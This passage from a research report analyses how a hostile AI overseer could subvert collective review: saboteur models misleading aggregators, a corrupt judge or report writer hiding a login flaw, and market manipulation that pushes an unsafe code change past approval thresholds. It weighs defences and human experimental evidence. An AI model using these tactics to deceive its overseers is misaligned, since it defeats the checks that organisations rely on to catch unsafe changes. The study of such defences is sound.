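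The loss was far greater on multiple-choice questions about a long passage. In the worst case, each model saw only part of the passage, the aggregator saw none of it, and one saboteur in the second layer cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. When the researchers removed the saboteur and its part of the passage, accuracy was 45.1 points higher, at about 89%. The missing model and text therefore account for only about 3 of the 48.5 points lost, and the saboteur's misleading text accounts for the rest.

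The aggregator was so vulnerable because it had no way to check what it read. One saboteur did less damage when the other models could all read the whole passage, which gave the honest ones the same evidence as the saboteur. Accuracy then fell from 97.4% to 87.8% with a Llama 3.1 70B aggregator, and from 98.2% to 71.8% with the smaller 8B version. On the open-ended requests, the loss was about the same at every aggregator size.

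Saboteurs also did less damage when they had read honest answers first. With the 70B aggregator, three saboteurs in the first layer reduced accuracy to 23.2%, but three in the second layer reduced it only to 64.2%. Reading honest text seems to have made the second-layer saboteurs' own text less misleading, because they did more damage when Wolf and colleagues made them ignore it. Corrupted participants in round-robin writing similarly often continued sound reasoning.

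Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against the worst case:

- **Vote over combinations.** The aggregator answers repeatedly, each time reading a different combination of the second-layer texts, and the most common answer wins. Accuracy rose from 44% to 61%.
- **Filter the texts.** A program sorts the second-layer texts into two groups by similarity of meaning and discards the smaller group before the aggregator reads them. Accuracy rose to 82%.
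- **Filter the answers.** The aggregator answers from different combinations, as in the vote, but the program then sorts these answers and discards the smaller group. Accuracy rose to 80%.
- **Label the texts.** The aggregator reads everything and learns which group each text belongs to. Accuracy rose only to 55%.

The vote may have done poorly because three texts can form seven combinations, and the saboteur's text appears in four of them. Filtering worked much better and recovered the whole loss on the open-ended requests. But it relies on the majority, so, like the median, it could discard a warning from the only overseer who noticed the login flaw.

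### What gives one adviser more weight

A decider that can work out the answer itself should be harder to mislead. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a "representative" model that sees the question and reads answers and reasons from five peers before giving its own answer. Between zero and five of the peers argued for a wrong answer.

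Most of the representatives withstood one or two hostile peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. They didn't have to follow the majority, but they behaved much as if they were counting votes. With all five peers hostile, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A model trained to reason at length before answering was similarly susceptible. The other models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

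Other results show hostile peers influencing the decision in ways that a vote could not. They did more damage when their model was more capable than the representative's. Ko and colleagues interpret this as an effect of apparent expertise, although a more capable model may also just write better arguments. Longer arguments also did more damage, even with a single hostile peer. When the peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy on questions about social bias. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on the questions where the text made the right answer clear, and almost nothing where the text left the answer open.

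Rhetorical style had the opposite pattern, harming only the more capable representative. When three hostile peers appealed to credibility, logic or emotion, the 14B model lost up to 7 further points where the text left the matter open, but the appeals had no effect where the answer was clear. They did no additional harm to the 7B model.

An organisation can reduce the effect of length by giving every overseer the same word limit, as Khan and colleagues did with their debaters. But the limit leaves an honest overseer less room to explain a subtle flaw, a drawback Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiment.

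### When the saboteur makes the decision

Wolf and colleagues always kept the aggregator honest, and Ko and colleagues did the same with the representative. If the saboteur is the judge, better arguments don't help, and the other participants can't outvote it. The judge could read four accurate descriptions of the login flaw and still approve the change. A hostile writer could leave the flaw out of the merged report, which would be less conspicuous.

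If an organisation chooses the decider at random from five overseers, one of whom is a saboteur that always wants approval, the saboteur decides a fifth of the time. At least 20% of unsafe changes then ship, even if an honest decider never makes a mistake. A majority vote among the same five lets through 18.1% if honest errors are independent. With one saboteur among eleven overseers, the random decider lets through at least 9.1% and the vote 3.3%. If honest errors have a correlation of 0.2, the vote lets through 21.8% with five overseers and 13.8% with eleven, and a randomly chosen decider would do better if it were nearly perfect when honest. Appointing a permanent decider puts the whole risk on a single choice, and an attacker who could pick which overseer to corrupt would pick the decider.

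The closest experimental evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who wrote a false belief about the topic into some model judges' instructions. These judges were misinformed, not hostile, but the debate often failed to correct them. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

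A panel of judges can outvote one bad member. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three Claude judges, two with a true belief about the topic and one with a false belief. After the judges read the debate, their majority vote was right 92.6% of the time. When the same judges then had to discuss the question and reach a consensus, they were right 81.9% of the time. The instructions had pointed two of the three toward the right answer, so the 92.6% is weak evidence of how accurate an ordinary panel would be. But the drop shows that even a well-informed majority can become less accurate when it has to agree with a misinformed judge.

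Irving and colleagues had already suggested a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges to counter human bias. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, the majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Individual accuracy did not improve when judges discussed the debate with one another (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). An organisation could therefore hold a debate to bring out the evidence and then have several judges decide by secret vote, which would again limit a hostile judge to one vote.

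A merged report is harder to put to a vote, because each writer would produce a different text. The organisation could instead show the final report to all the overseers and let any of them send it back if it omits their objection. This would stop a hostile writer from hiding the login flaw, but a saboteur could keep sending the report back to block a safe change.

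## How a market price responds to a saboteur's trades

A hostile judge can approve the flawed login change for free, but a saboteur in a prediction market can only move the price, and it has to pay for every cent of movement. Whether this protects the verdict depends on whether other traders have the money, knowledge and incentive to move the price back. It also depends on whether anyone eventually finds out if the change was safe.

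### Why a price works as a forecast

Suppose the organisation opens a market on the claim that the login change is safe. Traders can buy and sell "safe" and "unsafe" shares, and each winning share pays one dollar. A trader that gives the claim a 70% chance expects a "safe" share to pay 70 cents on average, so it expects to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. For this reason, Chen and Pennock's *Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010) treats the price as an approximate consensus forecast.

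The argument assumes that traders care only about their average profit. A trader who dislikes risk will stop before the price reaches the trader's own estimate. The argument also assumes that traders consider only the current trade, in which case, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains, each will trade until the price equals its belief. But a trader who expects another turn may first push the price the wrong way, hoping to profit later from the mistakes of traders it misled. A self-interested overseer can therefore trade like a saboteur for a while.

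### What it costs to move the price

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the automated market maker keeps a running total of the money that traders have paid in. With *q* shares sold in each outcome, that total rises and falls with the cost function

$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_j e^{q_j/b},$$

and each trader pays the difference its purchase makes to *C*. The price of a share is the rate at which *C* rises as traders buy more of it, and differentiating *C* gives the LMSR price formula introduced earlier. With two outcomes, raising a share's price from *p* to *p*′ costs *b* ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*′)].

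Suppose *b* = 100 and the price of a "safe" share starts at 0.5. The change is unsafe, but the saboteur buys 219.7 "safe" shares, which costs 100 ln(0.5/0.1) = 160.9 dollars and raises their price to 0.9. An honest trader can bring the price back to 0.5 by buying the same number of "unsafe" shares. These start at only 10 cents, so the purchase costs 100 ln(0.9/0.5) = 58.8 dollars. When the change is found to be unsafe, the honest trader collects 219.7 dollars, for a gain of 160.9 dollars, which is exactly what the saboteur loses. If the change had been safe, the saboteur would have gained 58.8 dollars and the honest trader would have lost the same amount.

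The amounts match because of how *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) sets up the payments. Each trader in effect replaces the previous trader's forecast and pays what that trader is owed for it. In the formula given in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), a trader who moves the probability of the outcome that happens from *p* to *p*′ earns *b* ln(*p*′/*p*), which is a loss if the probability fell. The organisation's total payment depends only on the first and last prices. Here the price ended where it began, so the saboteur's money paid for the whole correction.

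A larger *b* makes both the push and the correction dearer:

| *b* | Cost of pushing "safe" from 0.5 to 0.9 | Cost of restoring 0.5 | Price that 100 dollars can reach from 0.5 | Organisation's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.5 | 29.4 | 0.93 | 34.7 |
| 100 | 160.9 | 58.8 | 0.82 | 69.3 |
| 200 | 321.9 | 117.6 | 0.70 | 138.6 |

If every trader has 100 dollars, raising *b* limits how far the saboteur can move the price, but it also limits an honest overseer who has found the flaw. Chen and Pennock call the choice of *b* "more art than science". The blog post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests basing *b* on what the organisation is willing to pay for information, so that important questions get a larger *b*.

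If the organisation approves any change whose "safe" price is above 0.5, the saboteur only has to push the price just past 0.5, not to 0.9. Suppose honest traders have moved the price down to 0.20. With *b* = 100, pushing it up to 0.51 costs the saboteur 49.0 dollars. Moving it back to 0.20 costs the honest traders 93.6 dollars, because the "unsafe" shares they must buy cost more than the "safe" shares the saboteur bought. If the saboteur makes the last trade, nobody can move the price back. Returning the price to 0.5 never costs more than 69.3 dollars, however certain the honest traders were, so a saboteur with 100 dollars and the last turn can always get the change approved. The organisation could prevent this by closing the market at a random moment.

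### How a saboteur can make the price more accurate

An overseer that is 80% sure the change is unsafe, and finds the price of "safe" at 0.5, earns 19.3 dollars on average by trading until the price matches its belief. If a saboteur has just pushed the price to 0.9, the same overseer can earn 136.3 dollars on average, which gives it a good reason to spend another hour reading the code.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) builds this incentive into a model adapted from the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In Kyle's model, an informed trader places orders alongside "noise" traders, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's true value. A market maker sees only the combined orders and sets the price at its best estimate of that value. More noise lets the informed trader hide larger orders and earn more. In the simplest version, the informed trader's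 orders grow just enough to leave the price as accurate as before. If higher profits also lead traders to gather more information, the price becomes more accurate.

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator that cares about money but also wants the price to be near a target, and its dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the two. The other traders don't know the target exactly, but they allow for the push they expect, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target acts like extra noise and can raise the average accuracy of the price by making informed trading more profitable.

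These results depend on several assumptions. Hanson and Oprea's 2004 working paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, assumes that traders are risk-neutral and can choose how much effort to put into gathering information, though it allows for some irrationality. The improvement in accuracy is also an average over everything the manipulator might want. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a particular purchase does raise the price if other traders think the buyer may know something, and adds that the theory "isn't an absolute guarantee".

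The model fits a panel of five overseers poorly. The chance to profit from a manipulator attracts new informed traders to an open market, but on a closed panel only the four honest overseers can respond. If they are AI systems with fixed instructions and a fixed computing budget, a larger potential profit may not make them read more carefully. The saboteur in the login example also cares about which side of the approval threshold the price ends on, not about its distance from a target. If it pushes the price of "safe" only to 0.51, the overseer who is 80% sure of a flaw earns 20.5 dollars on average by correcting it, barely more than the 19.3 dollars it could have earned if the price had stayed at 0.5.

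### When the price stays wrong

The honest overseers can correct the price only if at least one of them knows it is wrong. If all four miss the login flaw, they will think a high price for "safe" is about right, and the saboteur will hardly need to trade.

Honest traders who do know better may lack the money to act on it. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market on an election with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a rich trader whose fixed estimate was too high. They also derived a formula for the price once it settles. If the whale holds a fraction ρ of all the money and its estimate is wrong by Δ, the price is wrong by

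$$\delta = \rho\,\Delta.$$

The formula applies when each trader's order is proportional to its money and to the gap between its estimate and the price. The price is then an average of all the estimates, weighted by money. Suppose the four honest overseers put the chance that the change is safe at 20%, and a saboteur with a fifth of the money trades as if the chance were 100%. The price settles at 0.36, the same result the organisation would get by averaging the five overseers' reports. To push the price to 0.5, the saboteur would need 37.5% of the money.

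In the simulation, the whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. Its estimate was only 10 percentage points too high, so by the formula 40% of the money moves the price by just 4 cents. A whale with a more extreme estimate would do the same damage with less money, so 40% should not be taken as a general safety limit. Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits on trade sizes or budgets. An organisation running its own market can easily give every overseer the same budget, but this doesn't help if one attacker controls several overseers.

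Some traders take the price itself as evidence. This is sensible in an honest market, where the price reflects what others have found, but it lets a saboteur's purchase pass for a discovery. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, model such a trader's belief as

$$\pi' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\pi,$$

where π is the trader's own estimate, *p* is the price and λ is the weight it gives to the price. Suppose an honest overseer's own reading of the code gives it a 20% chance of being safe, and the saboteur has pushed the price to 0.9. With λ at one half, the overseer's belief becomes 55%. It will still trade against the saboteur, but only until the price reaches 0.55, and the flawed change ships.

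Rasooly and Rozzi simulated 11 risk-averse traders with equal wealth and opinions spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider bought enough shares to raise the price from 0.50 to 0.55. Even with λ at zero, later trading undid only about 40% of the increase, because each trader would risk only a limited amount of money against it. With λ at one, the price did not recover at all. Recovery was greater when there were more traders or when their opinions were closer together beforehand. The simulated market maker used a different pricing formula from the LMSR, so the 40% figure may not hold under the LMSR, but the effect of copying the price should.

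Copying also affects how long an error lasts. Smart and colleagues gave a whale 30% of the money and varied how strongly the other traders followed the price. Weak or moderate copying made little difference to the recovery. When they relied entirely on the price, the error faded more slowly and the price swung back and forth. Errors also lasted longer when traders were slow to change their minds. But honest traders in this model receive new information about the true answer at every step. Overseers who reread the same code may learn nothing new, so a false price could last much longer.

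Finally, a saboteur may accept its losses. One that expects to steal thousands of dollars through the login flaw will pay $161 to get it approved. In laboratory markets, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that single-minded, well-funded manipulators could destroy the information in the price.

### When nobody learns whether the code was safe

A saboteur loses money only if somebody establishes that the change was unsafe. Prediction markets suit events whose outcome people can check reliably afterwards, as Chen and Pennock point out, but a hidden flaw may go unnoticed for years. If the organisation pays out on "safe" after a year without an incident, the saboteur in the worked example earns 58.8 dollars from the honest trader who corrected the price.

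If a low price leads the organisation to reject the change, nobody will see how it would have performed in use. One response is a conditional market, in which trades count only if the organisation ships the change and are otherwise refunded. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the general form, a decision market, as a set of conditional markets, one for each option, plus a rule for choosing an option from their prices.

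Some manipulation is free because conditional decision markets refund trades on the options that aren't chosen. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The markets put the chance of finishing a project on time at 60% with developer A and 80% with developer B. An expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%, so the expert sees no profit in trading on B at its current price. But the expert can raise A's price to 70 cents and push B's below that, so that the manager hires A. The expert then expects a profit on the A shares and gets a refund on the B trades.

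A similar problem arises with the login change. Suppose traders bet on whether shipping the change would lead to a breach, and the organisation ships it if the price of a bet on a breach is below 50 cents. The saboteur has pushed that price down to 10 cents. An overseer who is 80% sure of a breach could raise it to 80 cents, but then the change would not ship and the overseer would earn nothing. If the overseer stops at 49 cents, the change ships and it earns about 116 dollars on average. The saboteur gets a refund if the change is blocked and loses money only if it ships. A saboteur trying to block safe changes would get a refund whenever it succeeded and lose money only when it failed.

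In theory, the remedy is to make the decision partly random. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Yiling Chen and colleagues, which shows that a decision market rewards honest forecasts more than any others only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The creditworthiness study avoids this requirement, under certain conditions, by having participants report simultaneously. Otherwise, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option forecast to be worse. For the login service, that would mean occasionally releasing a change forecast to cause a breach.

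### Settling the market by audit

Code changes are easier to audit than hiring decisions, because an auditor can test a rejected change without releasing it. The organisation could audit a random sample of all changes, both approved and rejected, and refund all trades on the rest. If it audits one change in ten, the saboteur's average loss and the honest trader's average gain in the worked example both fall from 160.9 dollars to 16.1. Multiplying *b* by ten restores both, but the traders then need ten times as much money to move the price by the same amount.

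The auditor must also be able to find the flaw. Suppose audits catch only 60% of unsafe changes and never raise a false alarm. An overseer who is 80% sure that a change is unsafe then gives "unsafe" shares a 48% chance of paying out, and will trade toward a price of 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the organisation approves the change even though the overseer traded honestly. Traders are predicting what the audit will find, so the organisation has to lower its threshold to allow for flaws that audits miss.

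*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes that traders submit evidence as well as beliefs, which could make the audit easier. An overseer who had found the login flaw could then attach a test that uses it to open a stranger's account. The test would also give the other traders better evidence than the price.

### Settling it by the participants' own reports

If no auditor is available, the participants could vote on the outcome. Some public markets already do something similar when a result is disputed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, warns that a vote can fail when an attacker gains more from a false result than the voting system can make the attacker lose. Voters also have a reason to side with the majority they expect. In UMA, a widely used voting system, the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes.

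Traders who only want to make a profit can spoil such a market, even if none of them is a saboteur. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses two traders who take turns in a market and then vote on its outcome. If the second trader is likely enough to take part in the market, the first sets the price at 0.2 or 0.8 under the LMSR, and both then vote in a way that shares the profit between them. The first price shows only which outcome the first trader expected the second's information to favour.

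*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a more careful design. Participants report probabilities one after another, and the market may end at random after each report. The last report then stands in for the truth, because the last participant has seen every earlier report as well as its own evidence and so should have the best forecast available. The final few participants receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns money according to how far they moved the forecast toward the last report.

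Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each participant if all the others are honest and enough reports follow its own. The proof also assumes that participants start from the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Such independence is unlikely for five copies of one language model. When each participant's evidence is weaker, more reports must follow its own, so a panel of five may be too small.

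A saboteur breaks the condition that everybody else is honest. If five overseers each report once in random order, the saboteur has a one-in-five chance of going last, and its false report would then settle the market. If it goes earlier, the others will treat its report as sincere as long as an honest participant could have made it, so the final report will partly reflect the lie.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical of settling an ordinary market on its own final price, comparing such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate was settled this way, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected the replication results to settle it, so its success doesn't show that the method works when traders know in advance that the final price will be used.

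Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest placing trusted participants last, if the organisation has any. This would keep the saboteur from settling the market directly, but the trusted participants would still need enough evidence of their own to recognise a false report.

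## Experiments with manipulators in human markets

In theory, a saboteur's trades can make a price more or less accurate, depending on who is there to correct them. Economists have tested this by paying people to distort prices in laboratory markets and by placing misleading bets in real ones. The early laboratory experiments found almost no damage, but some later ones found a great deal.

### Manipulators everybody expected

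In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran eight sessions with 96 students, twelve per session. The students traded a share with three possible values. Half of each group could rule out one of the two wrong values, and the other half could rule out the other. No student could work out the share's value alone, but together they had enough information to identify it.

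In the sessions with manipulators, six of the twelve traders earned a bonus that grew with the median price, on top of their trading profits. The other six knew about the bonus and that it rewarded high prices. The manipulators bid more, but prices were no less accurate than in the sessions without them. The other traders compensated by accepting lower prices than they otherwise would have, as theory predicts when honest traders know which way a manipulator will try to move the price.

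But even without manipulators, prices in this experiment contained little information. When a share was worth 10 units more, its price was only about 2 units higher on average (a slope of 0.20, where 1 would mean that price tracked value perfectly). The manipulators had very little accuracy to destroy, so the experiment can't show that an accurate market would have stayed accurate despite them.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter took their market design from a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, whose main results rested on only a few observations. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated that experiment on a larger scale and largely failed to reproduce the results. However, markets combined the traders' information reliably when there was a separate share for each possible outcome and each share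 paid the same amount to every holder. Many prediction markets work this way, including the one in the login example, so a saboteur has more accuracy to destroy in them than in the design Hanson, Oprea and Porter used.

### Paying manipulators to mislead observers

A saboteur cares about a price because somebody will act on it. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues therefore added observers, who watched the market without trading and then guessed whether a share was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times out of three. The manipulators shared a target of 0 or 100, unrelated to the share's real value, and earned more when more observers guessed it.

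Without manipulators, watching the market made the observers' guesses better than chance, so this time manipulation could have reduced their accuracy. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

The manipulators in both experiments had reasons to limit their manipulation. They bore their own trading losses, and each would have preferred the others to pay for moving the price. A lone saboteur can't leave the cost to others and may not care about the losses.

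Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed both restraints. Eight traders, each with 300 units of cash, received the same kind of clue and traded for three minutes in each of 20 rounds. In 16 of the rounds, a single manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew the share's real value. Trading gains and losses did not affect the manipulator's pay, which depended only on how much money a group of forecasters watching the market put on the wrong outcome.

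Deck and colleagues also ran two sessions without manipulators. In one, the eight honest traders shared an extra 1,200 units, to test whether the extra money alone could distort prices. The table compares prices and forecasts with the best possible forecast, which is the probability a person would calculate from all eight clues. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Session | Correlation of average price with best forecast | Correlation of forecasters' bets with best forecast |
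|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulators, extra cash | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulators | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08, depending on experience |

When manipulators took part, the price contained essentially no information about the clues. Forecasters who had been in an earlier session did about as well as guessing. The ten newcomers did worse than guessing, as their bets correlated at −0.51 with the real outcome.

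Each treatment had only one session, which limits this evidence. In the session with manipulators, the same eight traders took part in all 20 rounds and the same four people took turns as the manipulator in 16 of them, so one unusual group could have produced the result. Even if the 20 rounds were treated as independent observations, the difference between 0.59 and 0.02 would fall just short of statistical significance in a standard test. The 30 forecasters in that session don't solve this problem, because they all watched the same market.

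The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds they were active in, while the honest traders lost 9% of their money on average. In the earlier worked example, the saboteur's losses paid the honest trader for correcting the price. Here the manipulators probably profited because they knew the truth and prices were generally too high. Even without a manipulator, a worthless share traded at about 60 on average. A manipulator who knew a share was worthless could sell it at 55, which made money and still left observers thinking it was more likely than not to pay out.

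### What the standing offers still showed

Traders in this market could accept somebody else's offer or post their own and wait. The manipulators took part in 57% of all trades but posted only 22% of the offers. Most open offers therefore came from honest traders, and the open offers still contained some of the information that was no longer in the price.

| | Share worth 0 | Share worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
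| Average price, no manipulator | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| Average price, manipulator present | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| Offers to buy minus offers to sell, no manipulator | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| Offers to buy minus offers to sell, manipulator present | −4.0 | −1.9 |

With a manipulator present, the gap between the two prices was small enough to be chance, but the gap between the two balances of offers was too large to be chance. The forecasters who earned the most in that session followed the standing offers and ignored prices, while those who earned the least followed prices. In a related experiment, Tila and Porter found that forecasters did better when they saw every offer and trade as it happened than when they saw only a summary of prices (*Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*).

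The offers would have been hard to interpret, however, because with a manipulator in the market, offers to sell outnumbered offers to buy whether the share was valuable or worthless. An observer who took the extra sell offers as a sign that the share was worthless would have been wrong about the valuable shares. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have needed to know the usual balance of offers in a manipulated market. One clue to manipulation was the number of trades, which rose from about 16 per round to 26 when a manipulator was active.

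A manipulator who knew that observers were watching the offers could also post misleading ones. Deck and colleagues do not rule this out. A market run by the LMSR has no standing offers to watch, because every trader deals directly with the automated market maker.

### A robot that looks like an insider

A manipulator may not need any information to mislead other traders. In *Information aggregation in experimental asset markets in the presence of a manipulator* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2010), a robot bought ten shares early in each round and sold them later, whatever they were worth. The twelve students who traded with it knew that an uninformed robot was taking part, but not how it traded. A share was worth 125, 375 or 525 units. In some sessions, four students knew the exact value and the rest knew nothing. In others, six or all twelve students knew one value that the share did not have.

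The robot raised the average price only when the share was worth 125 and four students knew it. The average price was then 303 with the robot and 234 without it. The uninformed students probably took an early purchase as a sign of high value because it could have come from one of the four insiders. By the last trade of the round, the price was 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

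The effect on the average price could be chance too, since Veiga and Vorsatz compared average prices in nine situations and only this difference was significant, and just barely. But in an earlier experiment they ran, with three insiders and fewer shares, a similar robot raised even the last price when the share had a low value.

If such effects do fade within a round, the timing of the decision matters. Closing the login market at a random time would prevent the saboteur from planning the last trade, but the market should stay open long enough for the honest overseers to respond. Otherwise, the organisation might act on a price that the saboteur's first purchases were still inflating.

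### Manipulation and mistrust

Choo and colleagues used separate shares for each outcome, the design that had combined information well in markets without manipulators. They ran 14 sessions, each with eight traders and four managers. In every round, one of three possible situations was real, and each trader knew one of the two that were not. The managers saw the prices of all trades and then voted on a policy. Choosing the policy that fitted the real situation earned each manager 400 units, and choosing either of the others lost them 400. The managers could also keep the status quo for a guaranteed 100.

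In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everybody learned at the start of each round whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and the honest traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators being present. For rounds without manipulators, the target-hit rate in the table refers to the policy that manipulators would have wanted.

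| Manipulators | What the others knew | Right outcome had the highest price | Managers chose the right policy | Target-hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Manipulators absent | 93% | 93% | 2% |
| Absent | 50% chance of manipulators | 95% | 76% | 5% |
| Present | Manipulators present | 75% | 59% | 21% |
| Present | 50% chance of manipulators | 68% | 43% | 20% |

The manipulators had no more money than the other traders, yet when they were present, the outcome with the highest price was the right one 18 to 27 percentage points less often. Managers chose the right policy about 33 points less often.

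Part of the harm came from mistrust. When manipulators could have been present but weren't, prices were as reliable a guide to the right outcome as before, but the managers chose the right policy 17 percentage points less often. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so its size is uncertain. The managers voted for the status quo more often and sometimes voted against the market. If a manager's vote had decided the policy, always backing the highest-priced outcome would have earned an average of 374 units in these rounds, compared with 237 for the managers' actual votes.

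With manipulators present, following the market would still have earned managers more on average than the safe 100, but their own votes were worth less than 100, which is worse than if they had never looked at the prices.

An organisation could avoid the losses caused by mistrust by committing to a rule, such as approving the login change if the price of "safe" is above a threshold. In the sessions where the managers never knew whether manipulators were present, always following the highest price would have earned 242 units per round. But this assumes that the manipulators would have traded the same way if managers always followed the price. They might have tried harder, since moving the price would have been more certain to benefit them. And in 5 of the 14 sessions, following the price in the rounds with manipulators would have done worse than keeping the status quo.

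### Markets that choose between options

A trader in a conditional decision market can sometimes profit from steering the organisation to the worse option, because the market refunds trades on the rejected one. Teschner and colleagues tested whether people take advantage of this. In an online experiment, 398 participants each traded alone with an automated LMSR market maker. Each participant knew how many black balls were in each of two urns and traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each. In one version, the organiser drew only from the urn with the higher price, so a participant could gain by pushing down the price of the better urn. When manipulation was profitable, it paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

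The participants exploited this much less than they could have. The worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the organiser drew from both urns, so there was no decision to influence.

Making the decision partly random, the remedy suggested by theory, did not help. When the organiser usually but not always chose the urn with the higher price, the worse urn still had the higher price 21.5% of the time. Because of the random element, the organiser drew from the worse urn 40.2% of the time. A less random rule would have led to fewer draws from the worse urn, but there was little manipulation for any rule to prevent.

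In a second experiment, 186 participants traded in pairs. Among lone traders, manipulation had added about 6 percentage points to the combined pricing error for the two urns. Among pairs, the estimated effect was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 10 points, so the true effect could have been just as large. Teschner and colleagues concluded that the presence of another trader eliminated manipulation, but the data are too imprecise to support that.

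These participants also had no stake in which urn the organiser chose, except through their trades. They were self-interested traders, not saboteurs, so their restraint is weak evidence of how somebody who stands to gain from the login flaw would behave.

### Small bets in 817 live markets

Laboratory markets run for only a few minutes, so they can't show whether a false price would last for weeks. Earlier field tests had suggested it wouldn't. The economist Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two election markets and found that prices soon returned close to their earlier levels. But with so few bets, they could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

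Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where users trade on thousands of questions. Its users traded with play money, which they could convert into donations to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They placed one bet in each market in the first group to raise its price by 5 percentage points, and one in each market in the second group to lower its price by 5 points. They placed no bets in the third group. Each bet cost at most about two dollars' worth of play money.

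The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days, with a margin of error of about 2.6. If a saboteur raised the price of "safe" from 0.48 to 0.53 and the login market behaved like the average market in this study, the price would still be about 0.51 two months later. That would be high enough to get the change approved if the threshold were 0.50.

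Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In the first week, the gap shrank by 33% in markets with more traders than the median and by 17% in the rest. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, it shrank by only 37%. The gap shrank by 47% when the same question appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, which let traders compare the price with an independent estimate, and by 23% when it did not. However, Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, and the differences for Metaculus and for the number of traders were only weakly significant.

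Rasooly and Rozzi also found the effect when they repeated the test in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, this time moving each price by 4 points. The prices moved back toward their earlier levels, perhaps faster than in the play-money markets, but a gap remained on each of the six days with complete data.

The study shows that false prices can last, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do. The bets were random, so about as many moved a price toward the truth as away from it. They were also small and made only once. A larger bet might attract more scrutiny, while a saboteur who bet repeatedly could do more damage. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate how easily a determined manipulator could move prices.

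### Why the results differ

No experiment changed only one of the features that differ between these studies, so any explanation of their disagreement has to rely on comparing them. Differences in how accurate the markets were without manipulators explain part of the disagreement. The markets in the 2006 experiment had almost no accuracy to lose, while in Choo and colleagues' markets the highest price was right more than 90% of the time without manipulators.

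The manipulators' incentives also differed between experiments. In the 2006 experiment, six manipulators shared the task of raising the price and paid for it out of their own trading profits. The manipulator in the experiment by Deck and colleagues acted alone and had nothing to lose by trading. Choo and colleagues' manipulators bore their losses, but each began a round with cash and shares worth about 250 units and could earn 1,000 from the managers' decision, so losing all 250 would have been worthwhile if it secured that decision. A saboteur who can make thousands of dollars from the login flaw is in a similar position, even if the organisation gives every overseer the same small trading budget.

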